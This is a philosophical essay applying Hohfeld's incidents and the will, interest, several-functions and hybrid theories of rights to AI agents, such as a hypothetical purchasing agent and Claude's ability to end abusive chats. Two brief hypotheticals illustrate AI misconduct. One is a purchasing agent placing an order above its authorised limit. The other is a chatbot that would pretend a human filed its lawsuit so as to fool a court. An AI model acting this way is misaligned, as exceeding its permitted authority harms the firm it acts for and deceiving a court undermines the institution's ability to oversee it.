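# Hybrid, kind-desire and several-functions theories of rights applied to artificial agents

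## What is a right, and what do the will and interest theories disagree about?

A right, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines it, entitles its holder to do something or be in some state, or to have others do or not do something. Examples there range from the right to life to the right to castle kingside in chess. People ascribe rights to adults, infants, animals, companies and nations. Given this variety, philosophers have asked what a right does for its holder, and two answers have dominated. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another party's duty, while according to the interest theory, it protects or advances its holder's interests.

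Will and interest theorists have argued for centuries without resolving their dispute. Leif Wenar (2005) proposed the several-functions theory in *The Nature of Rights*, and Gopal Sreenivasan (2005) independently proposed the hybrid theory in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*. Neither philosopher sided with the will or interest theory. Wenar added a kind-desire theory in 2013.

AI systems add new cases to the argument. An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues tasks by taking actions, whether or not it has experiences or makes choices in the full sense. Such a system can have real authority at work, such as over orders or deadlines, even though nobody can say with confidence that it chooses anything or that anything goes well or badly for it. Few published works apply the theories of rights to artificial agents, so reaching a verdict about one mostly means checking whether the facts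 meet a theory's stated conditions.

### The four incidents

Nearly everyone in the dispute starts from the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who wrote in the 1910s. He noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for four different legal positions and switched between them in the middle of an argument. Philosophers call these positions the Hohfeldian incidents: the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. The switching matters because, as Matthew Kramer (2025) stresses in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, having one kind of entitlement does not in general mean having another.

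A has a privilege to do something when A has no duty not to do it. A walker who finds a shell on a beach has a right to pick it up, but only in the sense that the walker has no duty to leave it there. A privilege puts nobody else under a duty, so if a faster walker takes the shell first, the slower one has no grounds for complaint.

A claim-right is different because it consists in somebody else's duty. A has a claim that B do something when B owes A a duty to do it. An employee's right to her wages is a claim-right because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. That right binds only the employer, but some claim-rights bind everyone, like a child's claim-right against abuse, which does not depend on any contract or promise.

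Privileges and claims determine what people may and must do, while a power is the ability, under a set of rules, to change one's own or another's rights and duties. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives the midshipman a new duty. Someone who makes a promise gives herself one. Powers can also remove duties. In an example from Wenar, a diner tells the waiter to skip the wine sample before pouring, which releases the waiter from the duty to offer it. This is called a power of waiver, and much of the dispute about rights concerns this kind of power.

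Having a power is different from being permitted to use it. Suppose a landowner has promised one neighbour never to sell her land to another. If she sells to him anyway, the sale is valid, because she has the power to sell even though she lacks the privilege of exercising it. Similarly, a clerk's signature may bind a company to a deal that the clerk was instructed not to make.

B has an immunity against A when A has no power to change B's rights and duties in some respect. For example, a tenured professor's right not to be dismissed for unpopular views consists in the university's lack of power to dismiss her for them. If the university sends her a dismissal letter on those grounds, the letter doesn't end her appointment.

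Most familiar rights are bundles. Someone who owns a computer has a privilege of using it, a claim that others leave it alone, powers to lend, sell or abandon it, and an immunity against other people selling it without the owner's consent. These elements usually occur together, so ordinary speech uses one word for all of them. But it is possible to have some without the others, and this will very often be the case for an AI system that somebody has given a few carefully chosen permissions.

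Every right is made of incidents, but not every incident is a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from H. L. A. Hart, the leading will theorist of the twentieth century. A city council has no power to award a given resident a pension, so the resident has, by definition, an immunity against receiving one, but nobody would call that immunity a right. Hohfeld's scheme therefore describes the parts that make up rights, but leaves open which combinations of those parts are rights.

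### Owing a duty to someone

Hohfeld left a second gap, which has become the main focus of the will and interest theories. A claim-right exists where one party owes another a duty, but he did not explain how to tell to whom a duty is owed.

Some duties are not owed to anyone in particular. Many people think the rich have a moral duty to give to charity. On this view, a rich man who gives nothing does wrong, but no particular person can complain of being cheated. A directed duty, by contrast, is owed to a particular party, whom the duty-bearer wrongs by breaking it. The duty-bearer then normally owes that party an apology, and perhaps compensation.

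A duty can affect people to whom it is not owed. Kramer imagines a country whose laws require John, a well-paid citizen, to pay each of his living parents at least $5,000 a year and to report them to a surveillance agency whenever they grumble about the government. Fulfilling either duty would affect his parents, but he owes them only the money. The duty to inform is owed to the regime, and it would be perverse to say that his mother has a right to be informed on. The will and interest theories both accept this conclusion but explain it differently.

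Every statement about duties and rights also depends on a system of norms, the body of rules under which someone ascribes the right. Legal rights come from a society's laws, moral rights rest on moral reasons, and customary rights exist by local convention, such as the diner's right to the wine sample. An organisation's internal policy can also be a system of norms. The same party can have a right under one system but not another. For example, Joseph Raz (1988) argues in *The Nature of Rights* that the right to political participation gives modern governments a moral duty to publish their plans before deciding on them, but notes that English law contained no such legal duty.

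The distinction between legal and moral rights matters for AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) separates rights that people might find it expedient to give these systems from rights grounded in the systems' own nature. A legislature could let AI systems hold bank accounts to make commerce run more smoothly, as legislatures do for companies. That would give the systems legal rights, but it would be no evidence about whether emptying such an account morally wrongs the system that holds it.

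### The will theory

Will theorists find the addressee of a duty by looking for whoever is in charge of it. In Hart's phrase, the right-holder is a "small-scale sovereign" over the conduct that the duty covers. Sreenivasan lists the three powers that make up full control on Hart's account:

- the power to waive the duty or leave it in place;
- the power to enforce the duty or not, once the other party has broken it;
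- the power to waive the compensation that the other party then owes.

When a householder hires a painter to finish her hall by the end of June, she gains control over his duty. In May, she can tell him that August will do. If he misses the deadline, she can sue or let the matter drop, and if he comes to owe her money for the delay, she can insist on it or forgive it. For a will theorist, this control is what it means for the painter to owe the work to her. Her husband may dislike the unfinished hall more than she does, but on this view he has no claim-right because he has no say over the painter's duty.

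Kramer, who rejects the will theory, summarizes it as the view that a party holds a claim-right if and only if it is "competent and authorized" to control the existence and enforcement of the duty. A party is authorized if some law or moral principle has given it the relevant powers, and competent if it has the mental and physical abilities needed to choose whether to use them. A company could authorize a coin to release its debtors if it lands heads, but the coin would not be competent because it cannot choose.

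Versions of the will theory differ over how much control a right-holder needs. Sreenivasan's rough formulation requires only "some measure of control", where Hart's three powers are the full measure and lesser amounts approximate it. Kramer's requires control at every stage that might arise. The difference matters when someone has only a share of the control, as most employees do over their employer's contracts.

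### The interest theory

Interest theorists instead identify the right-holder as the party whose good the duty serves. Two of the theory's several versions matter here because they are answers to different questions.

Raz holds that someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty, unless other considerations outweigh it. This interest comes before the duty and justifies it. In the case of a promise, Raz thinks the relevant interest is a general one in having promises made to oneself kept, and so in being able to form voluntary bonds with other people. So even a promise to do something useless gives the promisee a right.

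Raz adds that something can hold rights only if its well-being is "of ultimate value" or it is an artificial person, such as a corporation. Well-being has ultimate value if it matters for its own sake. A gardener under contract has a duty to water the plants, and watering is good for them, but the plants have no right to be watered because, in Raz's view, their flourishing matters only for the sake of other things. By Raz's condition, anyone who thinks dogs' well-being matters only for what it adds to human lives must conclude that dogs have no rights either.

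On Kramer's version, the holder's interest need not justify the duty. Whether a being holds a right depends on whether the duty, by its very content, protects some aspect of the being's situation that is typically good for beings of that sort, and on whether it belongs to the class of beings that can have claim-rights. The word "typically" allows for exceptions. Visa Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, retells Kramer's example of a son who has a duty to send his mother money every month. The money takes away her independence and she becomes an alcoholic, but she still has a right to be paid because regular income is normally good for people.

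Kurki suggests that the two versions may serve different purposes. Raz's theory treats rights as reasons for reaching a legal or moral conclusion, while Kramer's treats them as what exists once someone has reached it. On that reading, a lawyer could use Raz's theory to argue that a duty ought to exist and Kramer's to say who holds the right correlative to it.

### Where each theory struggles

The will theory has trouble with rights that nobody can waive. In many places a worker cannot sign away the right to safe working conditions, and most people would say this makes the right stronger. A will theorist has to say that a worker who cannot waive the right has a weaker right at best, and perhaps none. The theory also has trouble with beings who cannot choose. Infants, animals and adults in a coma control nobody's duties, so on the will theory an attack on a comatose patient breaks no duty owed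 to the patient.

Kramer thinks these objections are correct but admits that they beg the question, since each depends on the assumption that the will theory's boundary is in the wrong place. A committed will theorist can accept the result, as Nigel Simmonds does for very small children. He says that adults should care about their welfare, and that children's choices start to govern other people's duties only as they grow up. Most people will find the result harder to accept for the patient in the coma than for the toddler.

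The interest theory has trouble with third-party beneficiaries, people who gain from a duty that is not owed to them. If a woman holds a winning lottery ticket, her husband has a strong interest in the lottery paying her, but no right that it do so. Sreenivasan's test case is a promise made to one sibling to pay another £100. The theory also has trouble with rights that belong to offices and roles. A judge has a right to sentence, but no interest of the judge's could justify so much power over another person's life. Raz says that a journalist's interest in protecting sources deserves protection because it serves the public. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that the journalist's interest is then not sufficient by itself, although Raz's definition requires it to be.

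Kramer's version avoids Kamm's reply because it never required the holder's interest to justify the duty. It handles third-party beneficiaries with Bentham's test, which Kurki explains using the example of Mary, who lives on social security and spends part of it at the only grocery in the area. The state has a duty to pay her, and the grocer profits when it does. To find the right-holder, we list the facts that are sufficient to prove that the state has broken its duty, leaving out any that aren't needed. The list must include the state's failure to pay Mary, which is typically bad for someone in her position, but it need not include the grocer's lost sales. So Mary has a claim-right and the grocer doesn't. The test seems to match common sense, at least in simple cases like this one, but it doesn't solve the problem that roles pose for Raz's version.

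An artificial agent resembles the cases that both theories handle badly. It may be unable to choose, which is a problem for the will theory, and any authority it has comes with its job, which is a problem for the interest theory.

### Two hundred brackets by Friday

Suppose a firm uses an AI system as its purchasing agent. The firm's policy allows the agent to buy parts, release suppliers from delivery dates and stop dealing with abusive suppliers. A supplier has agreed to deliver 200 brackets by Friday for £1,000.

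Buying and releasing involve powers, since each changes what somebody owes. The order gave the firm a duty to pay and the supplier a duty to deliver. If the agent told the supplier that Monday is fine, that would remove the duty to deliver by Friday. Breaking off dealings involves at least a privilege, because under the policy the agent has no duty to continue them. These facts give the agent no immunity against the firm rewriting the policy.

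On both theories, the firm owes the supplier £1,000, since the supplier can forgive the debt and is better off for having the money. The obvious candidates for whom the supplier owes the brackets to are the firm and its purchasing agent. These facts alone don't settle which it is on either theory, and each theory requires different further facts. The answers below are inferred from the theories' stated conditions.

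A will theorist has to know who holds Hart's three powers. The agent has part of the first, since it can move the delivery date, but that is less than being able to cancel the delivery. We are not told who may sue if the brackets never come, or who may release the supplier from paying compensation. In an ordinary firm, a manager or a lawyer would decide both in the firm's name. The will theorist must also know whether the agent uses its own power or the firm's when it moves the date. The agent's competence becomes decisive only if those answers favour the agent. It must be able to choose, in the sense the theory requires, between releasing a supplier and holding the supplier to the date. If it cannot, it cannot hold the right under the will theory, whatever the policy is.

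If a human buyer did the same job with the same three permissions, few people would say that the supplier owed the brackets to her, even though she is plainly competent. If she resigned on Thursday, the supplier would still owe the firm Friday's delivery. A will theorist can agree by using Hart's own wording, because he described the right-holder's control as "exclusive" and the firm can overrule its buyer. On the looser formulation, which requires only some measure of control, the buyer has a claim-right to 200 brackets, and so does the AI system if it can choose. So a will theorist who wants the sensible answer about the buyer has to explain why control exercised for an employer does not count as the employee's own, and that explanation will also apply to the AI system.

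An interest theorist asks instead about interests. On Raz's version, the firm qualifies as a possible right-holder because it is an artificial person, and it has an interest in suppliers keeping their agreements with it. The AI system would qualify if it had welfare of ultimate value or if the law had made it an artificial person. The human buyer clearly qualifies, but it doesn't follow that the supplier owes the brackets to her. Raz remarks that some people, such as company directors, hold rights as the agents or organs of others, and that such rights reflect the interest of the principal, the party for whom the agent acts. Any right the buyer holds as buyer would then reflect the firm's interest in getting its parts.

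Kramer's version identifies the firm as the right-holder more directly. To prove that the supplier broke the agreement, one must show that the brackets had not reached the firm by the end of Friday and that nobody with authority had extended the date. The human buyer may have lost a bonus because of the delay, but the proof does not require showing that, so under Bentham's test she is in the same position as the grocer. The same is true of the AI system, even if it has welfare and late deliveries make its existence go worse, because the proof does not require showing that setback either. An interest theorist using this version can therefore say that the supplier owes delivery to the firm without first finding out whether the system has welfare.

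If the supplier's salesman abuses the human buyer by screaming at her over the phone, he harms her, and an interest theorist will say that he has broken a duty he owed to her, separate from anything he owes the firm. The permission to break off dealings then protects her as well as her employer. The same permission could protect the AI system only if the system has welfare. If it has none, the permission can still protect the firm from a bad supplier and spare the people who would have to read the messages afterwards.

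## Which of an AI agent's permissions and powers are rights on the several-functions theory?

Wenar thinks that rights serve six different functions for their holders, and that an incident has to serve only one of them to be a right. Will and interest theorists both assume that all rights serve the same function, though they disagree about what it is. Some of Wenar's six functions have no obvious connection with welfare, so his theory seems to allow that a purchasing agent could have a right to release suppliers from delivery dates even if nothing is ever good or bad for the agent. Whether the theory does allow this depends on details that Wenar had little reason to settle, since he was writing about human beings.

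### Every right is an incident

Wenar starts from how people ascribe rights. When we say someone has a right to do something, the right is a privilege, like a sheriff's right to break down a suspect's door, or a power, like a judge's right to sentence a criminal. When we say someone has a right that another party do or not do something, the right is a claim or an immunity.

The theory treats bundles of incidents the same way. Wenar analyses an arrested American's right to remain silent as a privilege of not speaking and a claim that the police not force him to speak. The privilege exempts him from the ordinary duty to obey police instructions, and the claim places a duty on the officers. Some rights need rewording before the analysis works. For instance, workers' right to a decent wage becomes a right that their employers pay them one.

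Wenar argues inductively that all rights are like this. He takes one right after another, shows which incidents it consists of, and invites readers to try others from a long list that includes fishing rights, the right to change one's name and the right to run for office. Somebody might still find a right that doesn't fit, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept this part of the analysis, though they disagree about its details.

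### The six functions

Wenar also found that each right in his sample performs at least one of six functions, and that each function belongs to particular incidents.

| Function | Incidents that can perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from a general duty | Single privilege | A driver's licence, which lifts the duty not to operate dangerous machinery at speed |
| Discretion over what to do | Paired privilege or paired power | A chess player's right to capture a pawn en passant |
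| Authorization to change someone's rights or duties | Single or paired power | A judge's right to sentence |
| Protection against harm or paternalism | Claim or immunity | The right against assault |
| Provision in case of need | Claim | A child's right to a decent education |
| Performance of an agreed, compensatory or otherwise specified action | Claim | An employee's right to his pay |

A paired incident gives its holder a choice that a single incident does not. The sheriff has no duty not to break down the door, but he may be under orders to do so, which leaves him no choice. The chess player has no duty either way, so she can capture the pawn or leave it on the board. Powers can also be single or paired. A diner has a paired power over the wine sample because he can waive it or insist on it. A judge who sentences under mandatory sentencing laws has only a single power. She can send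 the criminal to prison, but the law requires her to do so and sets the length of the sentence.

### Incidents that are not rights

The simplest theory, which Wenar calls the any-incident theory, is that every incident is a right. He doesn't know of anyone who has proposed it as a rival to the will and interest theories, but he thinks it does better than either. It includes the judge's power to sentence, which is a problem for interest theorists, and the child's claim against abuse, which will theorists have to reject.

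It includes too much. One example is the resident's immunity against receiving a pension from the city council. Another, also from Hart, is the privilege of not assaulting people in the street. Nobody has a duty to assault passers-by, so everybody has a privilege of not doing so, but it would be very odd to call this a right.

According to Wenar, neither incident is a right because neither performs any of the six functions. The immunity doesn't protect the resident, because a pension would neither harm her nor override her choices for her own good. The privilege doesn't exempt anyone from a general duty, because there is no general duty to assault people. This explanation also fits an unusual case that Simmonds imagines, in which receiving a pension would damage someone's reputation for a devil-may-care attitude. For him, the immunity starts to look both protective and like a right.

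Powers raise a similar puzzle. A burglar makes himself liable to prosecution by breaking into a house, so by Hohfeld's definition he has a power to change his own legal position. Yet the law gives him no right to do it. Wenar answers that the law does not authorize anyone to do anything by breaking it, so this power has none of the functions of a right.

The several-functions theory is the any-incident theory with cases like these excluded. An incident or combination of incidents is a right if and only if it performs at least one of the six functions.

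### Rights that don't serve their holders

The several-functions theory has its greatest advantage over the interest theory in explaining rights that come with a job. A traffic warden has a right to issue parking tickets, but the tickets are meant to improve motorists' lives and don't benefit the warden. An army captain may have a right to order units into battle, including his own, though this hardly benefits him. A judge's right to sentence exists for the sake of the community. On Wenar's theory, the authority these people have is enough to make their powers rights.

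Kramer denies that these are rights. He says that, strictly speaking, all rights are claims, and that the judge, the warden and the captain have only powers. Wenar replies that this saves the interest theory by changing how the word "right" is used. Laypeople, lawyers and judges all say that a judge has a right to sentence, and on Kramer's usage they are all speaking loosely.

Wenar adds rights that both older theories miss. A citizen may restrain someone who is attacking a third party, or may decide not to. This permission gives her no control over anyone's duty, and its purpose isn't to make her life go better. A police officer with orders to detain a suspect has a right to detain him, even though she may not choose to let him go.

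Many AI systems are more like the officer and the mandatory-sentencing judge than the captain. Suppose a shop's AI system must grant a refund whenever a customer returns goods within thirty days. If the system has a power here, it is a single power like the judge's. A will theorist would say the system has no right, because it cannot withhold the refund. On Wenar's theory, the lack of choice does not rule out a right, because a right can give its holder authority without discretion.

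### Is this an interest theory after all?

In 2007 Matthew Kramer, an interest theorist, and Hillel Steiner, a will theorist, argued that Wenar's several-functions theory is just a version of the interest theory and, despite its detail, too simple a version. They concentrated on his account of privileges and powers. In *State-of-the-Art* (2018), David Frydrych extends the charge to all the recent alternative and hybrid theories. He notes in *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?* that his argument builds on Kramer and Steiner's work.

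This charge is attractive because Wenar denies that the pension immunity is a right on the ground that a pension would do the resident no harm, which sounds like a remark about her interests. Wenar had anticipated this sort of argument. He points out that a will theorist could explain the case just as well by saying that the immunity does nothing for the resident's control over her own life. He also thinks the argument leaves the judge's right unexplained. If interest theorists explain that right by counting everyone's interests and not only the holder's, nearly every incident becomes a right. Even the immunity against receiving a pension benefits the taxpayers who would have paid for it.

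An interest theorist could instead use Kramer's qualifier "typically" and say that having authority is usually good for people, whatever the authority is for. This is more plausible for a judge than for a captain who has to order his own unit into battle.

It is hard to tell which view is right from human cases, because people usually benefit from having authority, options and exemptions. The two views would give different answers about an AI system without welfare. If the six functions make an incident a right only when they serve the holder, then no permission of such a system is a right, and Wenar's theory gives it no more rights than the interest theory does. But Wenar's definitions don't support this reading for every function. Protection and provision do seem to refer to the holder's good. Authorization requires only that a set of rules give the holder the authority to change somebody's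 rights or duties, which doesn't imply that the holder has a good of its own.

Another complaint is that a list of six functions explains nothing. It seems fair to ask why rights should have these functions and no others, and Wenar, who asks this himself, says that only history can answer it. People have been reshaping the concept for nearly two thousand years. Christian scholars disputed it in the Middle Ages, growing states used it to define official posts, and popular movements later used it on behalf of excluded or exploited people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions medieval debates about whether the pope had a right to rule an earthly empire and whether the poor had a right to take what they needed from the rich. Those debates concern a power and a privilege, and terms for such active rights seem to be older than terms for claims and immunities. Given this history, Wenar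 thinks rights need not have a single function, any more than furniture does.

That reasonably explains why the list is untidy, but it doesn't help much with a new kind of right-holder. If we knew a deeper reason why rights exempt, authorize and protect, we could ask whether it extends to machines, but the history explains only how people came to use the word "right" for one another. Almost all the rights in Wenar's sample are held by humans, so his induction supports conclusions about AI systems less strongly than conclusions about human holders such as sheriffs.

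### The purchasing agent, function by function

Wenar doesn't discuss AI systems, so this section applies his definitions to the firm's purchasing agent, which may buy parts, release suppliers from delivery dates and stop dealing with abusive suppliers. It assumes for now that the system itself holds whatever the policy appears to give it.

Authorization gives the agent its best case for having a right. When the agent tells a supplier that Monday is fine, it cancels the supplier's duty to deliver by Friday, and the firm's policy authorizes it to do this. The agent need not benefit from the later date, just as a traffic warden need not benefit from issuing a parking ticket. So if the agent holds this power, it has a right to release the supplier, whether or not it has welfare.

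An agent can sometimes bind a firm without having been given authority to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the legal doctrine of ostensible authority, under which a firm can have to honour a deal because its own words or conduct led the other side to rely reasonably on the agent's authority. Suppose the policy forbids orders above £5,000, but the firm has told its suppliers that the agent places all its orders. If the agent orders £8,000 worth of steel, the firm has to pay. Under the policy, the agent's power to bind the firm here resembles the burglar's power to make himself liable to prosecution. The order changes what the firm owes, but the policy gives the agent no authority to place it, and therefore no right to do so.

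**Discretion.** If the agent may either extend a deadline or refuse to, it has a paired power, and if it may either drop an abusive supplier or carry on, it has a paired privilege. Both appear to give it discretion. But a privilege is only the absence of a duty, so a filing cabinet also has a paired privilege, since it has no duty to open and no duty to stay shut. To avoid giving the cabinet a right of discretion, we have to require that the holder be able to choose. Wenar describes discretion as a kind of choice, but he doesn't say how much ability to choose it takes. An agent that compares a supplier's record with the production schedule before deciding is much more like a human buyer than like a cabinet. A will theorist would also ask whether it is enough like a human buyer to have the right, and Wenar's theory doesn't avoid that question for this function.

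**Exemption.** Suppose everyone on the purchasing staff must answer suppliers' messages within a day, and the firm applies this rule to its AI system as well. The system's permission to stop dealing with abusive suppliers then exempts it from a duty, so the permission is a right. But perhaps the system has no duties. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees doesn't give it a duty to keep the room warm, and the firm's instructions may be more like settings than orders. In that case the permission lifts no duty, just as everyone's privilege of not assaulting passers-by lifts none, so it isn't a right by exemption. The firm might still have a right to stop dealing with the supplier.

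**Protection.** The policy gives the agent no immunity, so suppose the firm's board adds one by deciding that no department head may reduce the agent's spending limit. Whether this immunity is a right depends on whether a reduction would harm the agent, and Wenar deliberately leaves the meaning of "harm" open. He mentions being worse off than one was, than one otherwise would be, or than one should be by moral, legal or customary standards. A system without welfare can't be worse off in the ordinary sense, so on these readings the immunity seems no more protective than the one against receiving a pension. He also mentions that harm might be a violation of an agent's sovereignty. On that reading, cutting the limit might harm the system even if it feels nothing and loses nothing it cares about, provided it has some sovereignty to violate. The immunity may well protect the firm from a reckless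 department head, but on Wenar's wording a protective right must protect its holder.

**Provision.** The agent can't do its job without electricity and up-to-date stock figures, and the firm might give its IT staff a duty to supply both. This hardly counts as provision in case of need. A delivery van needs diesel in the same sense, and we don't say it has a claim to diesel. A child's right to an education rests on the child's own need, whereas the need here is the firm's, because it needs the agent to work. The comparison with the van would fail if the agent had welfare and losing power were bad for it.

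A claim to the **performance** of an agreed action does not require its holder to have welfare or needs. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that under agency law, which governs people who act for others, a principal has a duty to indemnify an agent who acts within her authority. If a human buyer uses her own money to pay a courier to fetch the firm's brackets, she can expect the firm to reimburse her. The AI system has no money to spend, so there is nothing to reimburse unless the firm or the law gives it money of its own.

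The supplier's duty to deliver the brackets is another candidate, but it gives the system a claim only if the supplier owes the delivery to the system. Wenar explicitly sets aside the question of what makes a duty owed to one party and not another, and refers readers to Sreenivasan. We can therefore conclude from his theory that a claim to delivery would be a right of performance, but not whether the firm or its purchasing agent has the claim.

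### Whose power is it?

All these verdicts depend on the system holding the permissions. Perhaps it holds none, and the firm is only using it to exercise the firm's own permissions. A company's rubber stamp helps make a document a binding contract, but the stamp doesn't have the power to make contracts.

Sampaio's *I, Robot have rights! Haven’t I?* gives a general argument for classing AI systems with the stamp. Sampaio argues that duties, powers and liberties (Hohfeld's privileges) all involve action by their holders, so only something capable of intentional action can have them. The filing cabinet therefore has no liberties. Claims and immunities concern what other parties do or cannot do, so the law can give them to things that never act.

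Exemption, discretion and authorization are the functions of privileges and powers, so if the purchasing agent cannot act intentionally, it loses its best candidate for a right. It could still have claims and immunities, but protection and provision seem to require a holder that can be harmed or has needs of its own. Performance is the only function that raises neither problem, but Wenar's theory doesn't specify when anyone owes an AI system a performance.

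In *Which rights?*, a reply to Sampaio, Carpentier (2024) objects that claims and immunities also presuppose abilities. Nobody can enjoy a right to education without being able to learn, or an immunity from prosecution without being able to stand trial. That seems true of those rights, but it doesn't generalize far. A comatose patient's right not to be assaulted, for example, doesn't depend on anything the patient can do.

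Carpentier more usefully separates having a right from "actioning" it, which includes exercising, waiving, transferring and enforcing it. On his view, something has a right whenever a norm provides that it does, so the law can give rights to a river, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui, or even to a coffee cup. Actioning a right requires some ability to respond to reasons, so someone else has to act on behalf of a holder that lacks that ability.

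When a chief executive signs a contract, Carpentier says, the company has the power to make the contract, and the chief executive has a further power to exercise the company's power. Similarly, the firm can have the power to release a supplier while the purchasing agent has the power to use it on the firm's behalf. On Wenar's theory, the agent's power would also authorize its holder, so it would be a right. A human buyer likewise doesn't own the firm's contracts but has a right to change their delivery dates.

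The law gives some reason to doubt that the system holds even this second power. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites a definition on which agency arises only when the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and points out that software makes no such agreement. If that is the law, the purchasing agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, and a court would need another basis for concluding that the system, and not the firm, had moved the date. The firm's internal policy is a separate system of norms and needn't require such agreement. It could state that the system may release suppliers, and by Carpentier's low standard that would settle who has the right.

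The low standard is rather too easy to meet, since the firm could write the same sentence about its rubber stamp. The stamp is a mere means because somebody else decides each time whether to use it. When the purchasing agent agrees to Monday, no human may have considered the matter. One could reply that the firm decided in advance by adopting the policy, as the owner of a vending machine decides in advance to sell crisps for a pound. This seems right for the refund system, with its fixed thirty-day rule, but less convincing for an agent that examines each request and sometimes refuses. The refund system, which needs the least capacity for choice, is therefore also the one that looks most like a vending machine.

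Carpentier thought in 2024 that AI systems were quite unlikely ever to respond to reasons in the full sense, and he claims only that they are likelier candidates than rivers. On what he calls a very crude behaviourist account of action, a user's prompt is a norm that the chatbot attempts to obey, usually badly, whereas nothing a river does looks like an attempt to obey. He also thinks that the law could treat AI systems as acting even if, philosophically speaking, they don't. As an illustration, he imagines a country where all lawsuits are electronic and chatbots have free speech rights but no standing to sue. A chatbot there teaches itself to file a lawsuit. If the judge throws the complaint out, the chatbot has an incentive to pretend next time that a human filed it, and the courts will not be able to tell. But this shows only that the chatbot could get away with suing. A power is an ability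 that the rules confer, so the chatbot no more gains a power to sue by deceiving the court than a forger gains a power over an account by deceiving the bank.

### Ending an abusive conversation

Anthropic has already granted a permission of this sort. In August 2025, it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end chats in its consumer apps when a user is persistently harmful or abusive (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems, though it said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It tended to end simulated conversations of this kind when it could.

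Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It must not do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but can immediately start another or edit earlier messages to create a new branch.

Anthropic doesn't describe Claude's permission to end abusive conversations as a right, so classifying it means applying Wenar's definitions. A call-centre worker ordinarily has a duty to stay on the line, and permission to hang up on abusive callers exempts her from that duty. If Claude has a general duty to go on answering users, Anthropic's permission similarly exempts Claude and is therefore a right of exemption. This would be true even if Claude had no welfare, although possible welfare was Anthropic's main reason for introducing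 the feature. If Claude does have welfare, the permission may also protect it. Wenar notices the same combination in the privilege against self-incrimination, which exempts a witness from the duty to testify and so protects her from having to harm herself.

Within the limits, Claude also seems to have discretion, since nothing in Anthropic's description requires it to end a chat as soon as the conditions are met. Claude has no privilege to end the chat when someone may be in danger, because Anthropic has told it to stay in those cases. It is less clear that ending a conversation involves a power. The user can no longer send messages, but a broken cable would have the same effect without changing anyone's rights. Claude has a power here only if the user was entitled to continue that particular conversation and Claude's decision removes the entitlement.

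Claude is more like the purchasing agent than the refund system, because Anthropic leaves it to Claude to judge whether redirection has failed. This helps answer another possible objection, that Anthropic is declining to serve a customer and Claude is merely how it does so. The objection that Claude has no duties is harder to answer. Sampaio's argument applies to duties as much as to powers, so if Claude cannot act intentionally, it never had a duty to keep answering, and the permission does not exempt it from any duty.

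The feature doesn't give Claude an immunity, because Anthropic calls it an ongoing experiment and can change it. It also doesn't give Claude a claim that users stop abusing it, and a user whose chat has ended can continue in a new one. If a company forbade abuse of its models in its terms of use, users would have a duty not to abuse them. But they might owe that duty only to the company, just as a visitor who defaces a statue wrongs the museum and not the statue. Wenar's theory gives us no way to tell whether users would also owe the duty to the model.

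## To whom is a duty owed on the hybrid theory, and could it be owed to an AI system?

Sreenivasan's hybrid theory addresses only the question Wenar set aside, to whom people owe their duties. It starts from an existing duty and identifies the party, if any, to whom it is owed. It therefore covers only claim-rights and has no bearing on whether a power to release suppliers or a permission to end chats is itself a right.

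On the hybrid theory, people owe a duty to the party whose degree of control over that duty serves, by design, the party's own interests. Sreenivasan reached this formula by revising a simpler one for reasons unrelated to machines, but the two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the purchasing agent.

### The £100 promise

Suppose you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100. Nearly everyone agrees that you owe it to your brother to pay her. Philosophers disagree about whether you also owe it to your sister. Hart thought that you don't, while Kramer thinks that simply denying that you owe it to her begs the question against the interest theory. Pallikkathayil, in *Rethinking Rights*, notes that contract law in many places now leans towards Kramer's view.

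Sreenivasan avoids this disagreement by adding your sister's child to the example. Your sister will spend the money on the child, so the child gains if you keep your promise. If people owed each duty to everyone who benefits from it, you would owe this one to the child, which is hard to believe. Kramer accepts the point, and wrote that an interest theory which gave a right to everyone who might gain from a contract would not deserve further consideration.

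Kramer uses Bentham's test to exclude the child. In the 1998 version that Sreenivasan criticized, a party has a claim-right if proof of that party's loss is enough to establish that the duty-bearer broke the duty. Proof that your sister never received £100 from you seems to be enough, but proof that her child never received a present isn't, because your sister might have taken the money and spent it on herself.

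Your brother's case raises a problem for the 1998 test. He was never going to get any money, so his loss must be something like the disappointment of not seeing his sister get hers. Suppose you also have a grandmother who likes to see her grandchildren receive benefits. Her disappointment would prove the breach just as well as his does, so on that test you owe the duty to her too.

Sreenivasan can't find a good way to exclude her. We can't exclude her for not being a party to the promise, because your sister wasn't one either. Nor can we exclude her because her loss depends on your sister's, since your brother's loss does too. The clear way to exclude losses as too trivial is to count a loss only if the breach couldn't be proved without it, but Kramer had deliberately rejected that stricter test. Sreenivasan also points out that your brother might have released you from the promise. Your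 sister would then go without her £100 although you had broken no duty, so your sister's loss never proves a breach by itself.

Interest theorists have since repaired the test. In 2007 Kramer excluded interests that lie wholly in somebody else's doing well. In 2010 he added that the list of facts proving the breach may contain nothing redundant, which is the rule that excluded Mary's grocer. Kurki argues that the 2010 change answers both of Sreenivasan's objections. The list must include the facts that you haven't paid your sister and that your brother hasn't released you, and these make your grandmother's disappointment redundant. Sreenivasan repeated his criticisms in *Public Goods, Individual Rights and Third-Party Benefits* (2017), and Kurki is puzzled that he seems to ignore the new version.

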